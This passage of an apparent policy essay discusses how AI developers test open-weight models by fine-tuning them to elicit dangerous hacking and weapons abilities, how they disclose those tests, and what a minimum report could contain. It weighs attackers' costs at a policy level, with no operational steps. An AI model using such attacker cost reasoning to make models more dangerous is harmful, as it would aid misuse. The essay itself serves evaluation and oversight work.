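The proportion of ideas adopted is a poor measure of how thorough the study was, because the time limit had already ruled out the slowest ones. For example, paying biologists to write and check realistic flawed protocols would probably have taken months.

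METR's review is still good evidence that OpenAI's method was reasonable, and it led OpenAI to correct an important test. It is much weaker evidence for the upper-bound claim, because METR worked from documents, transcripts and a meeting. METR could suggest what else to try but could not find out how well those attempts would score.

### What developers disclose

Most developers disclose much less than OpenAI did for gpt-oss. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers had reported about elicitation with what the EU code requires. It found no information about elicitation for Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.AI's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The other three reported a range of methods. In the table below, "weapons" refers to tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

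| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing or repeated attempts | Hacking, weapons, alignment | Hacking, AI self-improvement | Hacking, AI research, deception |
| Tools | Hacking, weapons | Hacking | Hacking |
| A program around the model | Hacking | Tests not named | Hacking, AI research, deception |
| Improved prompts | Weapons | Tests not named | Hacking, weapons |
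| Version without refusals | Weapons | Tests not named | None listed |
| Fine-tuning on the dangerous task | None listed | Unclear | None listed |

The entry for GPT-5 is unclear because OpenAI reported "custom post-training", which included helpful-only versions and could have included more. All three companies have since released stronger models, so the comparison describes reporting in 2025 and may not hold for their latest system cards. In 2026 Anthropic still reported results from helpful-only versions, as in its influence-campaign tests of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

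Fine-tuning matters more for open-weight models, where reporting was also thin. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for the most popular 2025 model family from each of the ten organisations with the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Six of the ten mentioned filtering or selecting training data for safety. Tampering tests were mentioned only for gpt-oss, and not for any of the other families, which included Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and Phi-4.

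Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may have run tests without reporting them. Some of the ten models may also be too weak for the omission to matter much, since even extensive fine-tuning is unlikely to make a small, weak model good at hacking. But outsiders cannot tell whether a developer had good reason to skip the test or never considered it.

The gpt-oss study is the best-documented example, but its documentation has gaps. A reader would want to know seven things about the fine-tuning to judge whether it was enough.

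| Detail | Did OpenAI give it? | What it published |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Yes | A nearly finished version of the larger model |
| Amount of data | In part | 264 hacking challenges; the types of biology data |
| Computing power | No | The assumed attacker's budget, but not the cost of its own runs |
| Training method | Yes | Mainly reinforcement learning, with browsing for biology |
| Range of the search | In part | The other methods it tried for hacking and the most they added |
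| Effort curve | In part | The effect of more computing at test time, for one evaluation |
| Stopping rule | In part | Early stopping on a separate benchmark, for hacking |

From these details, outsiders can understand what OpenAI did and criticise its choices, as METR and others have done, but they can't tell whether more biology data would have raised the score. That would require an effort curve for data.

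### What an attacker could learn from a full account

Developers can reasonably object to publishing everything, because a complete account of how to make a model better at designing pathogens or breaking into networks would also serve as instructions for doing so. But some details are much riskier than others, and developers can publish some of the most informative ones fairly safely.

If 5% of training settings work well, an attacker who picks them at random needs 20 runs on average to find a good one. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack on their filtered models would cost roughly $100 to run, so publishing good settings for a model that size would save an attacker about 19 runs, or $1,900. The project that supplied their training documents cost more than $200,000, so publishing a dataset like that would save the attacker about a hundred times as much as publishing the settings. With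 a larger model, where a run might cost $10,000, the same 19 runs would cost $190,000, and the settings would need nearly as much protection as the data.

Totals are much less useful to an attacker. Someone who knows that a developer used 8,000 examples, 168 runs and 20,000 chip-hours still doesn't know how to write the examples or which run worked. An effort curve reveals a little more, because attackers can infer from a steep one that collecting more data is worth the money. Everyone deciding whether to trust the result can see the same warning. Lists of failed methods can also save attackers time, so a developer might publish only general descriptions, such as "supervised training on a stronger model's solutions", and withhold the details.

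The public may see only a summary, but confidential review lets someone independent see the rest. Under the European Commission's code, developers must tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model's abilities, what resources their testing teams had, and how different versions scored. They must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Because the samples are random, the developer can't pick only the transcripts that look reassuring.

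This arrangement works only if the reviewer can report an unwelcome conclusion, but in METR's case the company under review had the right to approve the text. SaferAI's researchers found that none of the 12 frameworks committed the developer to letting outside evaluators publish without interference. The EU code gives some protection to evaluators who study a model after it has gone on the market. The developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

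These evaluators also get free access to the most capable released version and to the one with the fewest safeguards, though possibly only through an interface that doesn't let them retrain the model. They can fine-tune an open-weight model themselves but may lack the developer's private test questions. A trusted institute could hold the questions and score models that outside teams submit.

A developer could also prove that it fixed its thresholds in advance without publishing them. Before testing, it would publish a cryptographic hash of the document containing its thresholds and stopping rule. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a file, and changing a single number in the document would change it. A reviewer who later saw the document under a confidentiality agreement could recompute the hash to confirm that the document was the original. This would have let METR check OpenAI's statement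 about pre-registered thresholds, though a matching hash would not show that the thresholds were sensible.

### A minimum report

A developer that relies on its own fine-tuning could publish a short report with the following contents:

- the attacker it assumed, including that attacker's access, skill, money and data
- the test, the danger threshold and the safety margin, with evidence that it fixed them before testing
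- each checkpoint it fine-tuned and how that checkpoint differs from the released model
- the number of training examples and the expertise of the people who wrote them
- the chip-hours and person-days it spent
- the training methods it tried, in general terms, including those that failed
- the number of runs and how widely it varied the settings
- the score at each level of effort, with the uncertainty
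- the stopping rule and whether the team followed it
- the date or events after which the result no longer holds

Little of this would require new work from a developer that has already run a careful study. Developers that sign the EU code already have to tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their case for release. Thresholds are the hardest item to publish, because they may show attackers which scores the developer considers dangerous. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same across models. As a compromise, it suggests showing updated thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before each evaluation.

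Suppose a developer reports a threshold of 70 and a best score of 58, after 168 runs with up to 8,000 examples. It fits several curves to the results, and they level off at scores between 59 and 65. A reader can see that even the highest estimate is 5 points below the threshold, which leaves some room for gains from better data and new techniques. If they expect those gains to add half a point a month, they would trust the result for about ten months, but a reader who thinks an attacker could obtain far better examples would trust it for less time and could point to the number they disagree with.

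The report would also expose weak tests. A developer that had made only one run from one checkpoint would have to say so. It could still release the model, but customers, journalists and regulators would know that its low score didn't establish a limit on what outsiders could do.

### The case against one fixed amount

A regulator could require every developer to spend a set amount on fine-tuning. This would be easy to check, but no single amount would suit every model. A compulsory $1 million test would have added about a quarter to the estimated $4.2 million cost of gpt-oss's original training run. For a model that cost $400,000 to train, the test would cost two and a half times as much as the training, and the model would probably be far too weak to need it. The EU code allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out a serious risk.

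It is also unclear what the regulator should count. Casper and colleagues note that researchers measure tampering in tokens, training steps, computing power and general effort, and have not settled on a standard procedure. A developer could easily meet a target for any of these with poor work, such as by spending 20,000 chip-hours on bad data or collecting 8,000 examples that all teach the same thing. In biology the scarce resource may be experts' time, while in hacking it may be realistic practice networks, so one number would not suit both.

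A fixed minimum can also become a target. Developers already have reasons to stop early, and a team that reaches the legal minimum while its score is still rising could claim to have done everything the law requires. The figure would also go out of date as outsiders found ways to get the same improvement with less effort. Legislators would have to keep revising it, and their revisions would probably lag behind changes in the techniques.

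Without a minimum, though, a developer can disclose a very small effort and still release the model. The EU code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in their reports, which makes sense for weak models. But someone who downloads a dangerous model can do the same harm whether its developer has 50 employees or 5,000, so it would be safer to base the exemption on the model's capability.

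A better rule would fix what developers have to report and let the amount of effort depend on the model. Regulators could ask little of a developer whose model scores far below the danger threshold. If the model comes within, say, 15 points of the threshold, the developer would have to spend at least as much on data, computing and expert labour as the assumed attacker could, and continue if the score was still rising. Because companies would then have an incentive to assume a poor and unskilled attacker, the regulator should be the one to describe the attacker, as the drafters of the EU code did for people who might steal the weights.
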